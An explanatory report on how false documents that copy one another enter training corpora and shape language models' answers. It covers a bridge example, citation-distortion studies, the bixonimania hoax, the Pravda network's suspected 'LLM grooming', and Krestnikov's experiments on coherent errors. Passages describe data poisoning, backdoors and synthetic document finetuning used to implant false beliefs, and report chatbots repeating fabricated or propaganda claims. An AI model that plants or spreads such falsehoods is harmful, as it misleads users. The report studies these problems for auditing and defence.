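# Misinformation networks in training data: how false documents that support one another become a language model's knowledge

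## What a misinformation network in training data is

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It picks up facts from its training corpus, the collection of documents it learns from, which for a general-purpose model includes a great deal of the public web, including its errors. A misinformation network is a set of documents in such a corpus that contain the same or compatible false claims and that copy, cite or otherwise support one another, by design or by accident. A person who reads a claim in forty documents will tend to treat it as settled, and may never find out that most of them relied on the same leaflet. When a model is trained on those documents, the corpus usually contains no record of which ones copied which.

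### A bridge with two opening dates

Suppose a bridge opened in 1884. A corpus contains fifty documents that date the opening, and forty of them give 1871. Their writers also changed the surrounding facts to match. The engineer's biography places the job thirteen years too early, and the anniversary notices put the centenary in 1971 instead of 1984.

| Opening date | Documents | Where the date comes from | Independent origins |
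|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 (false) | 40 | 31 from one tourist leaflet, 9 from one mistaken database entry | 2 |
| 1884 (true) | 10 | six separate records | 6 |

An independent origin is a source that did not take the claim from any other source in the set. The false date leads four to one if we count documents, but the true date leads three to one if we count independent origins. Counting origins doesn't prove the true date, since all six record-keepers could be wrong. But their agreement is evidence because they didn't copy one another, while thirty-one people who read the same leaflet add no evidence beyond the leaflet itself. The database entry makes the case harder than a single bad leaflet would, because it looks like outside confirmation, and someone would have to work out how two sources arrived at the same wrong year.

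The forty documents share a coherent error, a falsehood that follows one consistent rule or story from document to document. If they had given forty unrelated wrong years, the error would be random, and a careful reader could tell from the disagreement alone that something was wrong. The usual check of comparing the date with the engineer's biography fails here because the two agree.

### How a model acquires a fact

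Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

L(θ) = − Σₘ Σᵢ log P(tₘ,ᵢ | tₘ,₁ … tₘ,ᵢ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and tₘ,ᵢ is the i-th token of document m. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token that follows, and no term in the formula depends on whether the document is true.

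In an idealised version of the bridge example, all fifty documents have the same wording up to the year, and only two years compete. If the model gives 1871 probability p, the loss on that one token is −40 log p − 10 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 40/50, or 0.8. Counting origins instead of documents would give 2/8, or 0.25, but nothing in the formula corrects for shared origins. The 0.8 is a crude benchmark, because real documents differ in wording, training stops well short of the minimum, and other text about the bridge also affects the answer. Training might also favour true answers for some less direct reason, though *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) mostly found no such preference in small models when the false answers followed one consistent rule.

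Frequency does matter in practice. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the number of times a fact appeared in the corpus strongly predicted whether the model could recall it, and this relationship emerged early in training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about fictional things such as the fortieth government of Mars. In the main conditions, they inserted the passages ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. Each encounter immediately raised the probability of the fictional fact, but the gain then faded roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Verbatim repeats produced larger jumps than paraphrases but faster forgetting, so both ended at a similar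 level.

Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from this: if the gap between two encounters with a fact is too long, the model loses what it gained from the first before the second arrives, and it never learns the fact however long training lasts. A date that appears on only one page is probably lost this way. Copies shorten the gap, but it is far from obvious whether forty would shorten it enough in a web-sized corpus, so the presence of a network doesn't prove that a model has learned its claim.

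The variety of wording in the documents matters as well as their number. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

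The reason was that the models had tied the facts to different things. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. When a model had been trained on only one biography per person, a probe could hardly ever identify the person's employer until just before the employer appeared in the text, because the model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences. After a model had trained on five versions of each biography, a probe could identify the employer from the person's name alone. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, defining knowledge as information stored independently of the form in which it appeared in training, and memorisation as tied to a particular text.

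Lee and colleagues later found that paraphrase helps mainly when the model processes little text between adjustments of its weights, which would explain why Chang and colleagues saw no such benefit. Changing the genre helped more. Lee and colleagues took 36 recent papers, legal opinions and medical case reports and had another model rewrite them as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. In the run closest to ordinary pretraining, a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) scored 37.5% on factual multiple-choice questions after training on the originals with paraphrases, and 42.3% after training on an equal quantity of the rewritten versions alone. The gain was modest, from a base of 34.3%, but it grew with model size and occurred even though the rewritten texts contained the tested phrases less often.

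None of these experiments tested a false claim against a true one, so applying their results to misinformation networks is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because the training loss is computed the same way for both. When a date from a leaflet is copied into a biography, an anniversary notice and a database, it appears in the kind of varied contexts that helped learning in these experiments, even if nobody intended it to.

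Post-training is a shorter stage that follows pretraining and turns the model into a usable assistant. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared where models store facts before and after this stage. They gave a model a false statement, replaced one internal activation with its counterpart from a matching true statement, and mapped where the swap shifted the model's output towards "true". For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The study did not follow any particular falsehood through post-training, but its result gives little reason to expect that a wrong date learned in pretraining will disappear on its own.

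An assistant can also answer from retrieval, which means it looks up documents when it receives a question instead of relying on what training stored in its weights. It may then answer 1871 because of a web page it just found, even though its weights favour 1884, or the other way round. A false claim from a retrieved page needs a different repair from one stored in the weights, and the two also differ in how well they survive being challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models that received a false fact in the prompt abandoned it under repeated challenge more readily than models that had been trained on documents asserting it.

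### Errors that look similar

An isolated error has no supporting documents, as when one page gives the wrong year and no other page repeats it. A popular misconception is a falsehood that many people believe. It often has a misinformation network around it, but a network can also exist without a popular misconception. For example, forty documents can give the wrong date for a bridge even if hardly anyone has a view on when it was built.

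Hallucination is the term most likely to cause confusion, because many writers use it for any false output of a model. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for a narrower sense: an output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the text the user supplied. They give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo. Bang and colleagues do not count this wrong answer as a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. By the same test, "1871" is not a hallucination, but "1879" would be, because no document contains it.

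This distinction matters in practice because a common way of catching hallucinations misses network errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread. Ten answers with ten different years give an entropy of about 2.3 in natural units, eight answers of 1871 and two of 1884 give 0.5, and ten answers of 1871 give zero, the best possible score. A network's false claim therefore scores better the more fully it displaces the true one in the model's answers. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors and does not help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data.

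A backdoor is behaviour that training has tied to a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and that stays hidden until the trigger appears. A model repeats a misinformation network's claim in reply to ordinary questions, without a trigger. Both backdoors and misinformation networks can result from data poisoning, which means placing documents in a training corpus on purpose to change what a model does or says. But a misinformation network can also form without that intention, as in the bridge case, where nobody set out to deceive a model.

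### What "belief" means for a model

In this report, saying that a model believes the bridge opened in 1871 means that it behaves as if the claim were true, across direct questions, related tasks and challenges. The word implies nothing about inner experience. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of belief as "belief depth". They check whether a model uses the claim in tasks that only touch on it, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument, and whether its internal activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

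A single answer is weak evidence of what a model believes. A model that predicts text should continue the opening of a tourist leaflet with "1871" if that is what such leaflets contain, even if it answers "1884" to a plain question. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems but marked it as false when they asked it to criticise a text containing it, so neither "believes" nor "does not believe" describes it well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model may be playing a role, and that researchers cannot assume a model believes a claim even when they have deliberately trained it on that claim.

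### A laboratory stand-in

To study how false documents affect a model, researchers need a case in which they know the falsehood and every document that supports it. Real corpora rarely offer such a case, but researchers can create one with synthetic document finetuning. They have a language model write many documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a chosen claim as true, and then continue another model's training on them. Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they used 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news to blatant scientific errors. Once implanted, the plausible claims often held up under all their tests, while the blatant errors broke down easily.

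Synthetic document finetuning has clear limits as a stand-in for the bridge network. The model sees the synthetic documents together, after its ordinary training has finished, and all of them agree. The forty documents about the bridge are scattered through an enormous corpus that also contains ten documents with the right date. Synthetic document finetuning therefore works well for making models that hold a known false claim, which researchers can use to try out tests and repairs. It is a less reliable guide to what would happen to such a claim in pretraining.

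### What an auditor must find out

Someone who suspects that a model has learned the wrong date has four separate questions to answer.

1. Is the network in the corpus? Finding forty documents with the date 1871 is a start. The auditor must also show that the date is false and that the documents go back to two origins.
2. Does the model hold the claim? The forty documents may have left no lasting trace, or the model may produce 1871 only in text that resembles a tourist leaflet.
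3. Which documents caused it? All forty contain the date, but they need not have contributed equally, and the leaflet itself may never have been in the corpus.
4. Has the repair worked? Deleting the documents changes nothing in a model that has already learned from them. Further training on the correct date may fix the direct answer and leave the centenary in 1971, and it carries a risk of its own: Zucchet and colleagues found that finetuning a model on new facts quickly corrupted facts it had already stored.

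## How false documents come to support one another

Misinformation networks tend to grow through the same steps, though few go through all of them. Someone makes a false statement, by mistake or on purpose. Other writers copy or paraphrase it, and later writers cite the copies. The claim then enters a source that readers trust more than the original, such as an encyclopedia or a medical journal. A chatbot repeats it, and people publish new pages based on the chatbot's answer. Later searches can return those pages, and later training corpora may include them.

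Only the last two steps need a language model. The others are much older, and a neurologist measured them carefully in 2009.

### Citations without evidence

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one claim through the medical literature. The claim was that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid, which then injures the fibres. β amyloid is a protein better known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed index that had discussed this claim by October 2007. He recorded which other papers each one cited on the point and labelled the resulting 675 citations supportive, neutral or critical.

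Four papers with experimental data supported the claim, and six contained data that weakened or contradicted it. All four supportive papers came from the same laboratory, and Greenberg thought two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Later authors left out the critical data, which nobody had rebutted.

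Most of the growth came from papers with no data of their own. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, chains of papers in which each cites the one before. Paths multiply much faster than citations. If five papers each cite all five papers in an earlier group, and those each cite all five in a still earlier group, there are 50 citations but 125 paths from the newest group to the oldest. In Greenberg's network, 636 supportive citations produced 220,553 supportive paths, while 21 critical citations produced 28, so a reader who followed the references would have found support almost everywhere. A single review article lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by one research group, none of which reported experiments on the question, lay on 95%.

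Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. One study had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Other authors wrote that the protein builds up before any other damage appears, but cited papers that had offered this only as a hypothesis. Nine of the 37 citations on this point were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

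Greenberg then simulated a network in which every paper that made a supportive claim also acknowledged the equivalent critical data available at the time. In this simulation, five of the six critical papers ranked among the network's authorities, as judged by a link-counting method similar to those used in web search. The omissions were therefore enough to explain why the claim looked settled. Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and he studied only one claim, from his own field, so his study does not show how common such networks are.

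These networks also occur outside medicine. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two families of claims about irrigation, one about food and one about water. The food network has 764 documents and 660 citations, and the water network has 2,926 documents and 2,803 citations, so the average document cites less than one source for its claim. The researchers followed the citations to the final documents and looked for those that made the claim without a source or did not make it at all. An auditor of a training corpus can look for the same two failures.

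### Circles through a trusted source

In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, made up the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. Newspapers and books repeated it, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of these uses as its source, as Eric Randall recounted in The New Yorker in 2014. The journalists had consulted an encyclopedia and the encyclopedia had a published source, but every use of the name went back to Breves. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this kind of loop "citogenesis" in 2011.

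In a later hoax of this kind, a man invented a world championship in the card game 6 Nimmt! and declared himself the winner. He was behind both a website about the championship and a Wikipedia article that cited it, so the article only appeared to have an outside source. Chatbots with web search then repeated the claim that he had won. Because they found the claim by searching when someone asked about it, the hoax is evidence about retrieval and does not show that any model had stored the claim in its weights.

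### A meaningless phrase that models learned

The clearest evidence that models learn errors in training comes from an accidental one. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a technique, but the phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. In April 2025, Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced it in The Conversation to two-column papers from the 1950s. Software that digitised them had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later the phrase turned up in Iranian papers, probably through a translation error, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Like the false date in the bridge example, the phrase seems to have had two independent origins, both of them mistakes.

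Snoswell and his co-authors gave language models passages from the old papers to continue. GPT-3 and later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3 had no web search, so it must have picked up the phrase in training. The phrase probably came from Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages, but outsiders can't confirm this because the companies do not publish their training data. Completing a passage with the phrase also doesn't show that a model believes the technique exists.

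### Bixonimania

In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted a clear example to show her students how information gets into language models. She first mentioned the disease in a few online posts and then uploaded two fake preprints, which are papers released before other experts have reviewed them.

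Chatbots treated bixonimania as a real disease within weeks. Microsoft's Copilot described it on 13 April 2024 as an interesting and relatively rare condition, according to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), and Google's Gemini advised people to see an eye doctor. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000. Osmanovic Thunström found that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she ruled out the alternatives.

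The chatbots' earliest answers more likely came from web retrieval than from training, but the evidence is unclear for the later ones. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April 2024, thirteen days after Copilot's answer, so Copilot must have relied on the earlier posts. Those posts were only weeks old, while companies usually need months to train and release a model, and Copilot could search the web. Osmanovic Thunström points to training on Common Crawl, though she adds that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. She does not describe a test with web search switched off, which could have separated the two explanations.

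The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May. A human reader would have had trouble taking it seriously. It describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob from The Simpsons for its work in "advanced trickery". The "blue light" in the trial has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The reference list includes two papers on bixonimania dated 2023, a year before Osmanovic Thunström invented the disease. The preprint therefore came with its own fictional literature, and comparing the dates would have exposed it.

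The claim then reached a better-regarded source, the peer-reviewed medical journal Cureus. A paper there cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease look more credible to language models, but she gives no before-and-after measurements. Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after the journal Nature asked about it. The retraction notice, as quoted by Futurism, identifies "three irrelevant references", one of them to a fictitious disease. On 10 April, according to the withdrawal notice, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, credited to the invented authors Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024). The preprint had been online for nearly two years.

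Nature published a report on the experiment in April 2026, and much of the later press coverage draws on it. A corpus may now contain many articles about bixonimania that agree with one another because they all go back to Nature or to Osmanovic Thunström herself. The story they share is true, but an auditor would still be wrong to count them as separate confirmations.

Chatbots' later answers changed in ways that are hard to interpret. ChatGPT answered Nature that the condition was probably made up, then a few days later answered that it was real, Futurism reports. About a month after Nature's report, it replied to the Hindustan Times columnist that it did not recognise the word. Different search results, a new model version or the randomness in how chatbots choose words could explain each change, so none of the three answers shows what the weights contained.

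### When a chatbot's answer becomes a source

A person invented bixonimania, but machines can also generate false statements. When Lily Ray, a search consultant, used the answer engine Perplexity, its answer described a "Perspectives" update that Google had supposedly made to its search ranking in September 2025. Google had released no such update. The answer linked to blog posts by marketing agencies that appeared to be machine-written.

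Perplexity's answer came from retrieval, since it relied on the linked pages. It agreed with those pages, so it was not a hallucination in the narrow sense. Where the first blog got the idea is less certain, but a writing tool may have hallucinated the update. If so, Perplexity used another program's invention as evidence once the blog had published it.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, makes this step routine because the company's chatbot, Grok, writes its articles. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2, then the latest model in ChatGPT, had cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to just over a dozen questions. These citations are again evidence of retrieval. Grokipedia also adapted many of its articles from Wikipedia, so an answer that cites both encyclopedias may rely on only one original source.

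Invented references are a more common way for machine output to enter the scientific record. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* summarises an analysis by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues, who searched papers in the PubMed index for references to works that do not exist. The share of papers with such references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and they note that it coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. An invented reference is worse than the dead ends in Greenberg's network, where a reader could at least open the cited paper and see that it didn't make the claim.

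In these cases, chatbots repeated false claims from web pages, and machine-written text ended up on new web pages. None of the cases shows a later model learning the same false claims from those new pages, though this is plausible given how companies collect training data.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to put false claims into language models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it has 150 sites. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, they only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The German broadcaster NDR later examined the German edition and found over 800,000 articles from three years, as Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro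 chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports. About 80% of the sources were channels on the messaging service Telegram. Because so much of the material is republished, the number of articles is a very poor guide to the number of independent origins.

The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the network's main audience might be machines. The network's sites published more than three million articles a year, yet they were so awkward to use that human readers seemed an unlikely target. The group introduced the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false narratives to change what language models say. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the group's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes this aim as a "potential intent". The evidence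 for it is indirect, because cheap automation can also produce awkward websites.

NewsGuard then tested whether the network's claims reached chatbot users. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) describe the test in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false narratives that the network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each: an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

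Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different figure. Their explanation is the data void, a topic with so few good sources that a search finds whatever poor ones exist. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to back a false claim.

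All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to those that Alyukov and colleagues had matched to Pravda stories. The three questions on widely debunked claims produced none. The appendix by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, also lists none for NewsGuard's question about whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. When an author for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) informally tried the same claim, ChatGPT and Copilot called it false and linked to fact-checkers. The data-void explanation predicts this, since fact-checkers had already written about the claim.

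Differences in design help explain why NewsGuard found 33% and Alyukov and colleagues found 5%. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malicious, so its overall figure doesn't reliably show what an ordinary user sees. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding rules, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunks separately, but outsiders would need to see the answers to check how it sorted them.

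The Pravda citations in the second study were also concentrated, despite the low average. Nearly all of them came from Copilot, which gave only 80 answers to the ten narrow questions, so it must have cited a Pravda site in roughly four out of ten of those answers. The study used 13 questions in total, so a different selection could have changed the overall figure considerably.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, not only obscure ones. This argument is weaker than their data, because a campaign that floods the web would also have most success where nothing competes with it. Grooming and data voids therefore both predict citations on obscure topics. They reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, while a campaign aimed at data voids would be more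 selective. Bulk translation is evidence against careful targeting, but it can be deliberate and still succeed only on topics with little other coverage. An article in Lawfare takes roughly this combined view, in which false narratives benefit from data voids once they have saturated fringe sites.

Later tests mostly fit the combined view. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, examined AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. GDI chose topics with little mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). According to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, the British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation founded by the former Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin.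 NDR ran a small test alongside its study of the German Pravda site.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 election-related answers from four AI search assistants | Cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |
| GDI | 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Repeated contested or false claims in 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) |
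| Demos, as reported by Lasi.lv | 50 narratives, five models, three languages | Used the foundation's content in ways that could spread it in 16.6%; rejected or rebutted the claims in 52% |
| NDR, as reported by Centrum.cz | 30 questions | Cited the Pravda network in 2 |

These percentages measure different things. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues counted citations, and a chatbot may cite a source to reject it. GDI counted repeated claims, but chose topics on which it expected chatbots to do badly. Its result shows how often the two models fail inside a data void, but gives little information about how often users enter one. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 Mini, its model in the Demos test, had been available only to developers and was no longer in use.

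The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced chatbot answers about Ukraine per month. It multiplies each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, the share of Google searches that concern Ukraine, the number of answers per visit, and the share of answers that show Russian influence. This calculation in effect counts one visit a month for each person who uses chatbots for news, and it assumes that people ask chatbots about the same things they search for on Google. An error in any factor changes the total proportionally, so the estimate is better evidence that exposure could be large than of how large it is.

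The original worry about training data therefore remains largely untested. In its own summary, NewsGuard describes the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in exposure before the election and attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. To show that the Pravda network had changed a model's weights, researchers would have to get the model to produce the network's false claims with web search switched off, and then connect those claims to Pravda pages in the training corpus.

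## What training does with consistent falsehood

Suppose a misinformation network's pages enter a training corpus along with pages that contradict them. The training loss treats true and false pages alike, but a model can predict an error more easily if it follows a rule.

Expanding 3(2x + 5) gives 6x + 15. Suppose half of the documents in a corpus contain correct expansions and the other half contain mistakes. If all the mistaken writers follow one false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, they will write 6x + 5. A model can learn this rule from examples and apply it to brackets it has never seen. If the mistaken writers each make a different error, the model can learn that errors are common, but it can't predict a particular one unless it has memorised it.

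If half the documents give the correct answer, 6x + 15, and the rest are split evenly among four slips, a model minimizes its loss by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each slip 0.125. The loss on the answer is then 0.69 nats in a correct document and 2.08 in a mistaken one. If the mistaken documents all follow a single false rule instead, the model gives each of the two answers a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 nats for both. A consistent falsehood that is as common as the truth is therefore just as easy to predict.

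Scattered errors don't lead an ideal learner to the truth either, since it still gives 6x + 15 a probability of only 0.5. If real models favour the right answer over scattered errors, the reason must be how limited models learn in limited time. Whether they do favour it has to be tested by experiment.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problems

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems. A program generated 5,000 problems of four types (multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation), each with a worked solution. Every problem appeared in the corpus twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. In the random condition, each wrong solution had its own error. In the coherent condition, all wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so a model's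 preference for one over the other could not come from frequency or style.

The result depends heavily on the measure. Krestnikov's main one is the right answer's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong answer the error generator could have produced for the problem, 12 on average. A model that reproduces the proportions in its corpus scores 0.5, however many wrong answers there are. A score clearly above 0.5 therefore indicates that the model gives the correct answer more probability than its frequency in the corpus would explain.

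Research on contradictory training data has usually compared the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. The bracket example shows why this is misleading. The ideal model gave a probability of 0.5 to 6x + 15 and 0.125 to each of the four slips. The right answer is four times as probable as any one slip, so the model scores 100% on a pairwise test. But the right answer's share of the total probability is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, so the model has no preference between the right answer and the four slips combined.

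| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairs won by the right answer | Random errors: right answer's share | One false rule: right answer's share | One false rule: share when answers have equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

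With random errors, the pairwise test would suggest that models of every size strongly preferred the truth. Measured by the right answer's share, only the largest model shows a preference for the truth, and it is modest, at 59.0%. The smaller models' very low shares don't mean that they preferred falsehood. Krestnikov also trained models on arithmetic problems without any wrong answers, where the right answer's share should be close to 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, because the smallest models gave a lot of probability to answers that had never occurred in the training data.

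No model favored the correct answers when the false ones followed a single coherent rule. The models gave the correct answer more probability on 43.5 to 48.8% of problems, and most of the shortfall from 50% comes from answer length. The false answers were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct ones, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. When Krestnikov counted only problems whose answers had equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7 and 49.3%.

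A second mathematical corpus, without matched pairs of right and wrong solutions, gave nearly the same result at 86 million parameters, with 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against one false rule. Krestnikov also tried real text, 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. The coherent false version made the same substitutions throughout, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". After training on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs, the models favoured the original in only 46 to 49% of new pairs. A pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version, though Krestnikov could not control for length as in the mathematical tests.

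Scattered errors also do less harm because they split the probability among different wrong answers. A model usually gives one answer to a question, and the right answer may be more probable than any single wrong one, even if the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions to 500 problems, always choosing the most probable next token. Those trained with random errors solved 52.8%, and those trained with a false rule solved 35.5%.

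In the bridge example, the forty mistaken documents agree on 1871, so a model that matches the frequencies in the documents gives that year a probability of 0.8 and the correct year, 1884, a probability of 0.2. If the forty documents had each given a different year, each wrong year would get 0.02, and 1884 would be the most probable answer even though the mistaken documents outnumber the correct ones four to one.

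### When a model can predict which error comes next

A false system does not have to use the same error everywhere. For larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov created wrong answers to multiplication problems by adding a number from a fixed table of ten to the right answer. In one condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which number was added. These errors looked varied, but a model could learn to predict them.

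On new problems, the right answer's share was about 43 to 45% in this condition, compared with 54 to 57% when the errors were random and about 50% when a single rule produced them. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share stayed just below 50%. Except for the single-rule condition, Krestnikov calculated every share over the same set of possible wrong answers, so the number of wrong answers can't explain the differences among those shares.

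The right answer still received more probability than the particular wrong answer that the corpus would have given, 65% to 35% in a model with 474 million parameters. Its share fell below half, to 43 to 45%, only because other possible wrong answers also received some probability. The models may have moved towards the false system, or they may just have been less certain of the right answer, and Krestnikov's saved results aren't enough to tell which. The random and predictable conditions also used different problems. Still, the experiment shows that variety among errors is no safeguard in itself, since the truth's advantage over random errors disappeared once the errors followed a pattern that the models could learn.

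### Why the truth sometimes wins

Krestnikov started from the idea that training is a form of compression. Correct mathematics fits into a few compact rules, while random errors have to be stored one by one, so a model with limited capacity might do better to store the rules and leave out the errors. If so, the model should favor the truth more strongly over a complicated false rule than over a simple one.

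An early version of Krestnikov's work claimed to show that compression explains why models prefer right answers to false ones, but the current version withdraws the claim. The main evidence came from corpora with several competing false rules. When Krestnikov went from one false rule to two, the right answer won 79% of pairs instead of 47%, but its share of the probability hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The two false rules had split the false probability between them. Another experiment used a single false rule that depended on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If a longer table made the rule harder to compress, the right answer's share should have risen with table length, but at 86 million parameters it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3%, respectively. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments and no longer as a mechanism they measured. The current version also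 drops the claims that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every model size and that coherent errors do better than the truth because their text is simpler.

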